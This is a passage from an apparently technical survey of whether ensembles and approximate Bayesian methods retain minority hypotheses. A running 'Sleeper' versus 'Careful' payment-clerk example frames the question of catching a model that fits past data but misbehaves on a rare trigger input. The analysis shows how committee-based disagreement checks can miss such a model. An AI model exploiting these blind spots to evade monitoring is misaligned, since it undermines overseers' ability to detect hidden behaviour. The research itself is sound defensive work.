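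Later work is more doubtful about the strong claim that training samples from the posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) judges this claim likely false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy variant of gradient descent, would sample from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long run. Ordinary SGD has the same problem, and its distribution also differs from the posterior at small scales.

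*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) takes a middle position. It models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions of weight space are hard to reach. With reasonable training settings, the weights settle locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions are accessible. Tempering usually means taking the probability each hypothesis assigned to the data and raising it to some power. This would leave the ratio of Careful to Sleeper at two to three, since both assigned the same probability to the past payments. Accessibility could change the ratio by any amount. If Sleeper's weights are easy to reach from most starting points and Careful's are not, nearly every run could end at Sleeper, whatever the two hypotheses' posterior probabilities.

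### Committees inside a wide network

Kirsch proposes that a large network is an implicit ensemble, because its layers average over many units much as a deep ensemble averages over its members. The argument starts with explicit ensembles. If many networks are sorted into groups and their predictions are averaged within each group, these averages become more alike as the groups grow, and the disagreement between groups disappears.

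In the clerk's committee, disagreement between groups shrinks quickly as the groups grow. Each member is drawn at random, with a 40 percent chance of being Careful and a 60 percent chance of being Sleeper, and votes on the large transfer. The expected disagreement between single members, measured by mutual information over many draws, is 0.97 bits. It falls to 0.49 bits between averaged pairs and 0.06 bits between averaged groups of twelve. The members still contradict one another as much as before, but almost all of that disagreement is now inside the groups, where comparing group averages can't detect it. Kirsch states this as an identity in which total disagreement equals disagreement between groups plus disagreement within them.

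Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups in several ways, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. The networks had learned to classify small photographs of objects and animals, and Kirsch tested whether disagreement between groups could pick out photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. The usual score for this is AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50 percent. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them shrank towards zero, and AUROC slowly fell. The drop was as large as the gap between the best methods and basic ones, though it looked modest.

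Widening the networks had a similar effect. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of the hidden layers. Accuracy stayed about the same as width increased, while disagreement fell on both digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing. This time detection scores did not fall, and AUROC rose slightly, because unfamiliar inputs still ranked above familiar ones in disagreement. A system that queries on the most disputed 1 percent of inputs would therefore lose nothing here, but one that queries above a fixed level of disagreement, set on a smaller network, could stop querying altogether. The ranking is not always preserved, since earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath found much worse detection in ensembles of this kind trained on photographs.

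If wide networks average over hidden members, it should be possible to extract those members. Kirsch took one wide digit-classification network and trained ten masks, each of which keeps only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. He trained the masks to classify the training digits well and to differ from one another. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, they were worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures than the original network's output entropy, which doesn't require a committee.

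For large image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks normally average their features over all parts of the image before choosing a class. Without the averaging, each part yields its own prediction, which gives up to 49 "members" for one type of network and 256 for another. For the largest committees from one family of networks, setting aside the images on which members disagreed most improved accuracy on the rest more than using the ordinary score did. Calibration was worse throughout, and the results were mixed overall.

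Kirsch says that none of this proves that implicit ensembling causes the collapse. The image experiment is especially weak evidence that one network contains rival hypotheses, because all 49 members share the same weights and differ only in which part of the picture they process. A member that processes grass and a member that processes a dog's head will disagree about the photograph even if the network contains only one hypothesis about what a dog looks like.

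### Making a committee by perturbation

*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds ensemble members from one trained network instead of searching for them. It repeats three steps for each member.

1. Add random changes to the weights of a hidden layer. These can be fairly large, because step 3 compensates for them.
2. Run a set of training examples through the altered layer.
3. Refit the next layer so that its outputs on these examples match the original network's as closely as possible.

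The correction can cancel a disturbance only where the training examples predict it. At a new input x, the change that remains is

next layer's weights × [change at x − Σ αᵢ · (change at training example i)]

where "change" is the effect of the random alteration on the hidden layer's signals, and the αᵢ are weights that come from the refit. For an input like the training examples, the sum nearly equals the change at x, and the member behaves like the original. For an unusual input the two may differ, and then the members spread out.

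Building a committee this way takes very little extra training time. One image network took 8,010 seconds to train, and the method added at most about 100 more, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Running either kind of committee takes the same amount of computation, because every member still has to process the input. Detection was also competitive, as the AUROC scores below show. "Near" images resemble the training images and "far" images do not. Mahalanobis distance, a method without a committee, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

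| Method | Small photographs, near | Small photographs, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed and corrected | 91.6 | 95.1 | 76.5 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed only | – | – | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 91.1 | 94.6 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.0 | 93.3 | 78.8 | 92.6 |

These scores use the entropy of the committee's average prediction, so they mix disagreement with the members' own uncertainty. On simulated robots, the committee had the best AUROC for very unfamiliar movements in 9 of 11 environments. In a separate study, its AUROC for a humanoid robot was 34 percent, so it was usually more uncertain about familiar movements than unfamiliar ones. Quint warns that unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily increase disagreement.

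If the finished network is Sleeper, every committee member matches Sleeper on past payments by design, and the members' scores on the large transfer scatter around Sleeper's score. Suppose a positive score means "release" and the scatter is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If Sleeper's score is 1, each member has a 16 percent chance of answering "hold", and a committee of 20 has a 97 percent chance of including at least one member that does. If Sleeper's score is 4, the committee's chance falls to about 0.06 percent. A real Careful would hold the transfer in both cases, because its answer doesn't depend on Sleeper's score.

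A perturbed committee can therefore flag the transfer without containing a good member, as long as the transfer produces unusual hidden-layer activations and Sleeper is not too confident. That may be enough for the clerk's office, which only needs a query. But the mixture bounds depend on the weight given to the true hypothesis, and we have no reason to think this committee includes it.

### Rival hypotheses or noisy copies?

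Tests on unfamiliar pictures can't answer this question. A network trained on digits has no right answer for a photograph of a shirt, so disagreement among its parts doesn't show that any part has learned the intended rule. A better test would use data that two known rules fit equally well. For example, if every large payment in the clerk's records had gone abroad and every small one had stayed in the country, "hold large payments" and "hold foreign payments" would fit equally well. The experimenter would train one network, extract its parts, and try them on large domestic payments and small foreign ones.

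If the parts are rival hypotheses, some should follow the size rule on nearly all of these payments and others the destination rule. If they are noisy copies, nearly all should follow the finished network's rule except on scattered payments. With 100 test payments, a rival would disagree with the network on almost all of them, and a copy that flips one answer in five would disagree on about 20. Quint provides a related measure, the covariance of members' deviations across pairs of inputs. Deviations that rise and fall together over many payments would be an early sign of a rule, although inputs that the network represents similarly can produce the same pattern.

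The experimenter would also need a control, because extraction can create a hypothesis that the network never used. Kirsch's masks are a likely example, since their training explicitly rewarded difference. The control would be a second network whose training data include enough large domestic and small foreign payments for it to learn the size rule. If the same extraction still produced parts that followed the destination rule, it would be creating rival hypotheses rather than finding them. Those rivals might still be useful for deciding when to query, but they would not show which hypotheses the training had left open.

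A mixture guarantee would also need weights that reflect how probable each hypothesis is. Kirsch obtained ten sub-networks because the experiment trained ten masks, and 49 image members because it used a seven-by-seven grid. If one of the ten sub-networks turned out to be Careful, its one-tenth share would reflect the number of masks, not the probability of that hypothesis.

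## Do approximate Bayesian methods keep the minority hypotheses?

A Bayesian posterior would assign each hypothesis a probability, which the parts extracted from a single network lack. For a neural network, a hypothesis is one setting θ of all the network's weights. Bayes' rule is easy to apply to any one θ, but rescaling the results into probabilities requires a sum over every possible setting. This is infeasible for millions of weights, so practical methods approximate the posterior. Researchers mostly judge these approximations by average accuracy and by calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. But a committee can catch Sleeper only if the approximation keeps hypotheses that hold a small share of the posterior.

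### The price of dropping a mode

Variational inference replaces the posterior p with a simpler distribution q, usually a separate Gaussian (bell curve) for each weight. It adjusts q to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(θ) · ln[q(θ)/p(θ)]

Each term carries the factor q(θ), so a hypothesis that q leaves out adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is under p.

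Suppose the clerk's posterior has two modes, regions of high probability with almost none in between. Sleeper's mode holds 0.9 of the posterior and Careful's holds 0.1. If q has the same shape as p on Sleeper's mode and is zero elsewhere, then q equals p/0.9 on that mode, and the divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. Over 10,000 training payments, that is about 0.00001 nats per payment. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the divergence falls to about 0.001 nats. In general, when q omits a mode with a small posterior weight, the divergence in nats is about equal to that weight.

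Under the exact posterior, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information on the large transfer is 0.47 bits. Under q, every committee member drawn is Sleeper, so the committee never disagrees and the mutual information is zero.

A single Gaussian wide enough to cover both modes would fit much worse because it would also cover the gap between them. If a tenth of q lies where its density is e⁵⁰ times the posterior's, that region alone adds 5 nats to the divergence. A mixture of two Gaussians could represent both modes, but finding the second would reduce the divergence by only 0.105 nats. The method also estimates the divergence from draws of q, which come from regions q already covers. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), is infinite for any q that leaves Careful out, but estimating it requires draws from p, which would make q unnecessary.

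### Variations on one solution

Three other common methods build their members around a finished training run.

| Method | How it produces members |
|---|---|
| Laplace | Measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, then draws from a Gaussian that is wide where the loss is flat |
| SWAG | Fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passed through in its late stages |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random units during training and also in use, so that each pass acts as a different member |

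If the run ended at Sleeper, all three methods produce variations on Sleeper. Like the members of Quint's perturbed committee, these variations may happen to disagree on an unusual payment, but the methods cannot search elsewhere for Careful.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers from different random starting weights, then sampled around individual solutions in four ways, including dropout and a Gaussian similar to SWAG's. The samples made nearly the same predictions as the solution they came from, even when their weights were far from that solution's. Networks trained from different starting weights had almost perpendicular weight vectors and made much more varied predictions.

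Less accurate networks disagree more because they make more errors, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the sampled network's error rate. A network that misclassifies 10 percent of images and disagrees with the original network on 8 percent would score 0.8. Separately trained networks still gave the best combination of accuracy and diversity, and their lead grew on harder image sets and with more powerful networks. This was good evidence that deep ensembles reach several modes where the local methods reach one, but it did not show that they reach every mode or reach each one in proportion to its posterior weight.

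BatchEnsemble tries to get the same variety at close to the price of one network. All members share a weight matrix W, and each member i rescales its rows and columns with two short vectors of its own:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For four members and a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this takes about 1.01 million numbers instead of 4 million.

In making this saving, BatchEnsemble appears to lose most of a deep ensemble's diversity. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, January 2026) compared the two methods on small photographs. Disagreement, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence (which equals mutual information when members are weighted equally), was 0.037 for the deep ensemble, 0.022 for dropout and 0.002 for BatchEnsemble. BatchEnsemble's accuracy was 93.8 percent, against 94.1 percent for a single network and 95.2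 percent for the deep ensemble. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's four members almost never disagreed, and their weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those open to a deep ensemble. I would not rely on that result, because a set of measure zero can still pass close to many of the other combinations, as a thin sheet can pass close to many points in a room. Their measurements are more convincing, but they come from fairly small networks trained for 75 epochs (passes through the data). The original BatchEnsemble paper used wider networks and 250 to 375 epochs, and did not report how much the members differed.

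### Sixty million epochs

Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't assume any shape for the posterior. A sampler takes random steps through weight space and, if it runs for long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the posterior surface and uses the whole dataset to compute the force on it at each step.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on networks of realistic design, using 512 specialised chips. For one image classifier, they ran three chains of 290 samples each, and each sample took 70,248 passes through the data (epochs). The total was more than 60 million epochs, enough for 300,000 ordinary training runs of 200 epochs. They used HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation,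 comparing each method's predictions with HMC's on ordinary test images.

| Method | Same top label as HMC | Average difference in predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Deep ensembles, which many people regard as a non-Bayesian shortcut, came closer to the HMC reference than variational inference did. But these figures compare averaged predictions, which can look right even when the minority hypotheses are missing. For example, if HMC gives "release" a probability of 0.9 and a variational fit gives it 1, the top label is the same.

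The researchers also checked whether the chains had explored the same regions, by comparing the variation between chains with the variation within each one. The chains looked well mixed for 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on images and 98 percent on film reviews, but badly mixed for some individual weights. A single chain produced varied predictions, apparently by moving through connected regions of high probability, although it would be very unlikely to jump between isolated modes.

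No such check can prove that the sampler has finished, because, as Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues concede, the chains could miss a region that holds most of the posterior. The check would be useless for the clerk, because the chains' predictions on past payments would look perfectly mixed even if no chain had ever visited Careful.

### Sampling in 2026

Sampling has since come to require far less computation. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it now takes about as much as ordinary training if each chain starts from a trained network. They cite successful runs on image networks of 11 to 73 million weights and on 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. In a small regression test, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks.

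Prediction is still slow, because each sample is a complete network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions can take up to 1,000 times as long as a single network's, even with the work spread over ten processors. They accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks, and say exploration is the main bottleneck.

Fast samplers also introduce bias because they estimate each gradient from a small batch of data, and the estimate is noisier in some directions than in others. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, proved that this uneven noise changes the distribution that one promising sampler converges to. Rescaling the directions to even out the noise helps a great deal. On one ten-dimensional test problem with correlated noise, it reduced their measure of squared bias from 0.502 to 0.055, although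 the version without batches reached 0.0001.

The usual way to handle multiple modes is to train several networks separately and start a chain from each. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes this two-stage method, the Bayesian deep ensemble, as a recent remedy for poor exploration. It gives a better estimate of each mode, but if the chains never cross between modes, each mode's share of the samples is the share of chains that started there. If two networks ended at Careful and eight at Sleeper, Careful gets a weight of 0.2, whatever its posterior probability. Weighting the modes correctly would require chains that cross, or a separate estimate of each mode's probability.

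Researchers are developing samplers that can move between modes, but they test them on much smaller networks. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses a network with two hidden neurons and seven parameters. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) uses up to 550 parameters. At that size, its average loss on new data was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for a standard sampler, but its results varied more from run to run. A sampler can get stuck in one branch of the loss surface and take exponentially long to escape, especially when the data tightly constrain the network, according to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

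### Adapters for language models

For language models, most of this work concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. A posterior over the adapter is much easier to work with than one over the whole model. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods on models of up to 14 billion parameters, drawing ten samples or training ten adapters. On a commonsense reasoning task, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than a single adapter when training data were scarce. With more data, all the methods gave similar results.

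Two of their findings show that such scores are weak evidence about minority hypotheses. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single adapter's confidence by one tuned number, was competitive on calibration, although a single adapter has no other members to disagree with it. Variational methods often beat deep ensembles, even though they fit a single Gaussian to the adapter and therefore cover at most one mode.

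Some sampling methods are deliberately restricted to one mode. One of the two priors in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) is a Gaussian centred on the fitted adapter, which keeps the sampler nearby. That suits a study of local geometry, but a committee drawn this way would lose every distant alternative. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) runs chains over adapters, and notes that deep ensembles and local approximations get their diversity without running a chain.

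Even with an exact posterior over adapters, the committee covers only hypotheses that some adapter can produce from the frozen model, because every member shares that model. If the frozen model is Sleeper and no small adapter would make it hold the large transfer, Careful isn't in the hypothesis set.

### Which guarantee fails

Freund and colleagues' theorem for query by committee uses disagreement among the members to measure error. This works only if the members and the truth are drawn from the same posterior, and members drawn from an approximate posterior don't meet that condition.

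Suppose two rules have posterior weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and differ on 20 percent of payments. Two exact posterior draws disagree on a payment with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 3.6 percent, so the learner makes its first query after about 28 payments on average, and the answer shows which rule is right. If the sampler only ever draws the rule with weight 0.9, the committee members never disagree. The learner then stops after the set number of payments without a disagreement, with a 10 percent chance that its rule is wrong on 20 percent of payments.

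Their allowance for a wrong prior doesn't help when the sampler never reaches a mode. The sampler then behaves like a prior that gives that mode zero weight, which makes the limit on inputs infinite. The penalty method of Dasgupta and Tosh has a similar problem. It never reduces a rule's weight to zero, but the rule can't trigger queries unless the sampler sometimes draws it.

Approximate sampling has proven guarantees for linear classifiers. *Query by committee, linear separation and random walks* notes that the straightforward sampling method takes exponential time, and turns the task into sampling from a convex body. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues later used a random walk to solve this kind of problem in fewer dimensions. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) gives a running time that grows roughly as d³/λ², where d is the number of dimensions and λ is the permitted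 total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the exact distribution give to any event.

Each draw then has a chance of at least p − λ of coming from a group of rules with posterior weight p. λ therefore has to be smaller than the weight of any minority worth keeping. The variational fit that dropped Careful's mode is exactly 0.1 from the posterior, so a guarantee with λ = 0.1 would allow it.

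Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the d³/λ² bound by 10,000. The bound in *Active Learning of Classifiers with Label and Seed Queries* (2022) grows as m⁵ ln(m/ε), where m is the number of dimensions and ε corresponds to λ. In 15 dimensions, the same reduction less than doubles this bound, if the version space is not much longer in some directions than others.

These results depend on convexity. If two linear classifiers fit the data, so does every classifier on the straight line between them, and the walk never has to cross a gap. The proofs therefore cover a case where separate modes can't occur. I know of no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

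### Rare or out of reach

A committee can lack Careful because Careful has little posterior weight or because training seldom reaches it. Suppose Careful holds 0.1 of the posterior but only one training run in 1,000 reaches it. Ten exact draws from the posterior would include it 65 percent of the time, and a deep ensemble of ten about 1 percent of the time. If Careful instead held 0.001 of the posterior and one run in ten reached it, these chances would be reversed.

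Whether a deep ensemble counts as a set of posterior samples depends on how closely these numbers match. Samplawski and colleagues write that in principle it samples from the true posterior, while Sommer and Rügamer say it is a valid approximation only in special cases. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, credits Wilson and Izmailov with the Bayesian reading but says ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods. It also describes a modified version by Pearce and colleagues, which performs approximate posterior inference by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior. Sommer and Rügamer's view seems safer, because the match that Mingard and colleagues found covers common ways of labelling ordinary inputs, and a minority hypothesis is by definition uncommon.

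More draws or a better prior can recover a hypothesis with low posterior weight, but one that training seldom reaches requires a different search, such as other architectures or starting points. To find out which problem they had, experimenters could build Careful by adding labelled large transfers to the training data, then estimate the posterior weight around it using only the original data. If that weight were large but no ordinary run ended nearby, training would be the problem.

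*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a known case of the second kind. In a standard set of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are black in every image. The network multiplies their value, zero, by a weight, so the data don't constrain that weight, and its posterior equals its prior. Exact sampling therefore gives each ensemble member a random value for the weight. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes this weight to zero.

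Suppose the clerk's payment form has a field that was blank on all past payments, and the large transfer is the first to fill it in. Models drawn from the exact posterior respond to the field differently, which could trigger a query. In a deep ensemble, the weight penalty shrinks every member's weights on that field toward zero, so the members all ignore it and agree without any evidence that it is irrelevant. Without the penalty, those weights would stay at their random starting values, and the members could disagree.

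### When the exact posterior misleads

The same example is the best argument against treating the exact posterior as the ideal. On heavily pixelated photographs, an HMC average was right 44 percent of the time and a single ordinary network 69 percent, although the average was more than 5 points more accurate on clean images. The random weights turned meaningless noise into wrong answers. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues blame the prior, under which a pixel that never varied in training is as likely to matter as any other. Their replacement prior gives weights little variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. It improved accuracy on most kinds of corruption but did not fully solve the problem.

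This result is less damning than it looks for a committee that queries. Averaging the random reactions is harmful, but disagreement among them is a correct sign that the data never settled the question. However, the committee also queries whenever something irrelevant changes. The new prior would remove many of those queries, along with some that the clerk's office needs.

A wrong likelihood can instead reduce a minority hypothesis's weight too soon. If a program counts ten copies of one payment record as independent evidence, and the record favours Sleeper by two to one, the copies together will favour it by 1,024 to one. Deliberately sharpening the posterior has a similar effect. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that networks predict better with a "cold" posterior, one raised to a power 1/T with T below 1. For two hypotheses with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, T = 0.5 reduces the minority's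 weight to 1.2 percent, and T = 0.1 reduces it to about three in ten billion. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced most of the benefit to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image, and found that T = 1 worked best on film reviews. Sommer and Rügamer give a similar explanation but also cite the choice of likelihood as a cause.

Better sampling can't correct a prior that disfavours the true hypothesis. If the prior makes Sleeper a million times as probable as Careful, even a perfect sampler will produce Careful only about once in a million draws.

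## Do networks trained separately on the same data make different errors?

A deep ensemble may cover several modes of the posterior, but a committee can detect an error only if some of its members don't make it. The members usually differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They share the same data, architecture and objective (the measure of error that training reduces).

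Each of these shared parts can lead every member to the same mistake. If the clerk regularly marked a fraudulent supplier's payments as routine, every network will learn to release them. Correct labels can also favour a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the label in the training data, so a new seed would probably not have helped. Gradient descent also tends to find the simplest rule that fits. If "hold foreign payments" is easier to learn than "hold large payments" and both fit the records, nearly every network may learn the foreign rule.

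Changing the random seed produces useful variety among networks when more than one solution fits the data and training doesn't always reach the same one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that get about the same test score but behave differently on other data.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

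The researchers then tested whether the copies used a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and on swaps like this the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50. Random slips would largely average out over a category of sentences, so a range this wide means that the copies had learned different rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies relying on the shortcut and those using grammar lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Small random differences were therefore enough to lead copies of the same pretrained model to different modes.

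D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. Of ten networks trained to detect eye disease, two had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on a fifth. The evidence from ten skin-condition classifiers was weaker, and most of the variation between skin types could have been sampling noise.

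A designer can't use ordinary test scores to find the good member. Among the ResNet-50 copies, those scores had little or no correlation with accuracy on corrupted photographs. The scores also depend partly on which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of the spread came from differences in true accuracy.

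### Errors that every member shares

The same 100 copies of BERT were all wrong on 526 of 9,815 ordinary test examples, which is about a third of a typical copy's errors. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of those examples probably have incorrect labels, but others require counting or basic knowledge of the world.

The shortcut produced shared errors as well. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but the copies got an average of only 1 percent of such sentences right, and none got more than 4 percent. In a committee of five copies, the chance that at least one would be right about a given sentence is at most about 5 percent, so all five would almost always be wrong together. Disagreement would therefore almost never expose the shortcut on passive sentences, though it would on many swapped ones.

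Published agreement rates give a lower limit on how often two members share an error. Two networks can't both be correct more often than either one is, so any agreement beyond that rate must be on the same wrong answer. The table applies this to the BERT copies, ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues trained 30 times from one pretrained model. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

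| Network | Test | Each is right | Two agree | Two give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary sentences | 84% | 93.1% | At least 9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 84.0% | At least 8.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 49.1% | At least 23.2% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 93.6% | At least 7.4% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 74.7% | At least 22.7% |

The networks disagree more often on the unfamiliar photographs, as query by committee requires, but they also share more errors. If two separately trained ResNet-50s requested a label whenever they disagreed, they would request labels for about half of the ObjectNet images, and at least 47 percent of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

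### How different does training have to be?

Classifiers with different architectures still share many of their errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers with a wide range of designs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent. Since the classifiers' average accuracy was 75.6 percent, both were wrong on about 17 percent of images, compared with about 5 percent if their errors had been independent.

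In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) varied parts of training in turn. They paired a ResNet-50 with other models of similar accuracy (74 to 78 percent) and counted the images that exactly one model in each pair classified correctly.

| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Exactly one is right | Accuracy of the pair combined |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.5% | 77.3% |
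| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Objective | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training data, often with the objective | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

ALIGN, which learned to match images from the web with their captions, was at the top of the range. Even so, the pair's errors were far from independent, since independent errors would leave exactly one model right on about 36 percent of images. Both models were wrong on 12 to 13 percent of images, compared with 19 to 20 percent for two seeds and about 6 percent under independence. Some of the remaining overlap must come from ambiguous or mislabeled images, which no choice of ensemble members can fix.

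A designer limited to a few ensemble members should therefore vary the training data and objective before varying the seed. Models from different developers differ in all of these ways, and the next section covers how much that helps.

### Disagreement in very wide models

The experiments so far date from 2019 to 2023 and used models that are small by the standards of 2026. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, asked what disagreement between members measures when each member is large enough to fit its training data exactly. They proved their results for random-feature models, which compute D random functions of the input and train only the weights θ in their sum:

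h(x) = (1/√D) · Σ θᵢ · φ(ωᵢ, x)

Each new seed gives new values of ω, which stay fixed during training. With more features than training examples, many choices of θ fit the data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights.

Their main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such models gives the same prediction on every input as one infinitely wide model, h∞. The variance among the members is their average squared distance from the average prediction, so it must equal

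variance at x = average of [h(x) − h∞(x)]²

Disagreement therefore measures the expected change in a member's prediction if that member were made infinitely wide. In this setting, very wide members agree on every input, including a large transfer unlike anything in the records.

Two further results cover conditions closer to practice. An ensemble of M models with D features each makes nearly the same predictions as one model with M × D features, if D is large. Training with a small penalty λ on large weights changes the main result by at most a constant times λ.

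Dern and colleagues conclude that the variance is generally not a standard measure of uncertainty. There is an exception if the features behave like independent Gaussian random variables. With N training examples, the variance is then

variance at x = r²(x) · S / (D − N − 1)

where r²(x) is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process (an exact Bayesian method) would report at x, and S is the same for every input. The most disputed inputs are then the ones the data cover worst. Even so, the amount of disagreement depends on the width. With six training examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 raises the divisor from 193 to 1,993, so disagreement falls about tenfold although the data have not changed. Disagreement among Kirsch's digit classifiers also fell as they became wider.

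For ReLU features, which are common in neural networks, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's uncertainty in simulations. Disagreement is still related to missing data, because the general formula keeps the factor r²(x), so disagreement is zero on the training inputs and can appear only away from them. But a second factor also varies with x, so more disagreement no longer necessarily means less data.

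These results only partly carry over to trained networks. Once a random-feature model has its features, training has a single solution, so the ensemble members are noisy copies of one rule. Deep networks learn their features and can end in separate basins, as the BERT copies did. The theorem therefore leaves out feature learning, which could give a committee both Careful and Sleeper. In a check on California house prices with 12,000 training examples, ensembles of small neural networks had about the same average error as single networks of equal total size. Abe and colleagues earlier reported similar behaviour in image classifiers.

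### Diversity that cancels out

If seeds alone give too little variety, a designer might try to train it in. An obvious method is to train all the members together and minimise the error of their average prediction. For squared error,

error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average

Joint training therefore rewards spread. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) showed that members can increase their spread without improving the committee's predictions. Suppose a payment's true risk score is 50 and two members both predict 50. If one moves to 90 and the other to 10, their average is still 50. The spread and the members' average squared error both rise from 0 to 1,600, while the committee's error stays at zero. The paper calls this learner collusion, although it requires no intent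 or communication.

On ImageNet, Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training was 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than separate training for all eight network designs they tried. In four regression tasks, they corrected each member's predictions for its constant offset from the group average, and about half of the apparent diversity disappeared. This correction would not remove offsets that vary between inputs, so the genuine share may be even smaller. Removing a few members also raised the error sharply, because the remaining members' offsets no longer cancelled out.

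Constant offsets make disagreement useless for choosing queries, because the members differ as much on a routine invoice as on the large transfer. Giving spread more weight in the training loss makes the problem worse. If that weight exceeds the weight on the members' own errors, the loss can fall without limit while the predictions become less accurate.

### Agreeing on the past, differing elsewhere

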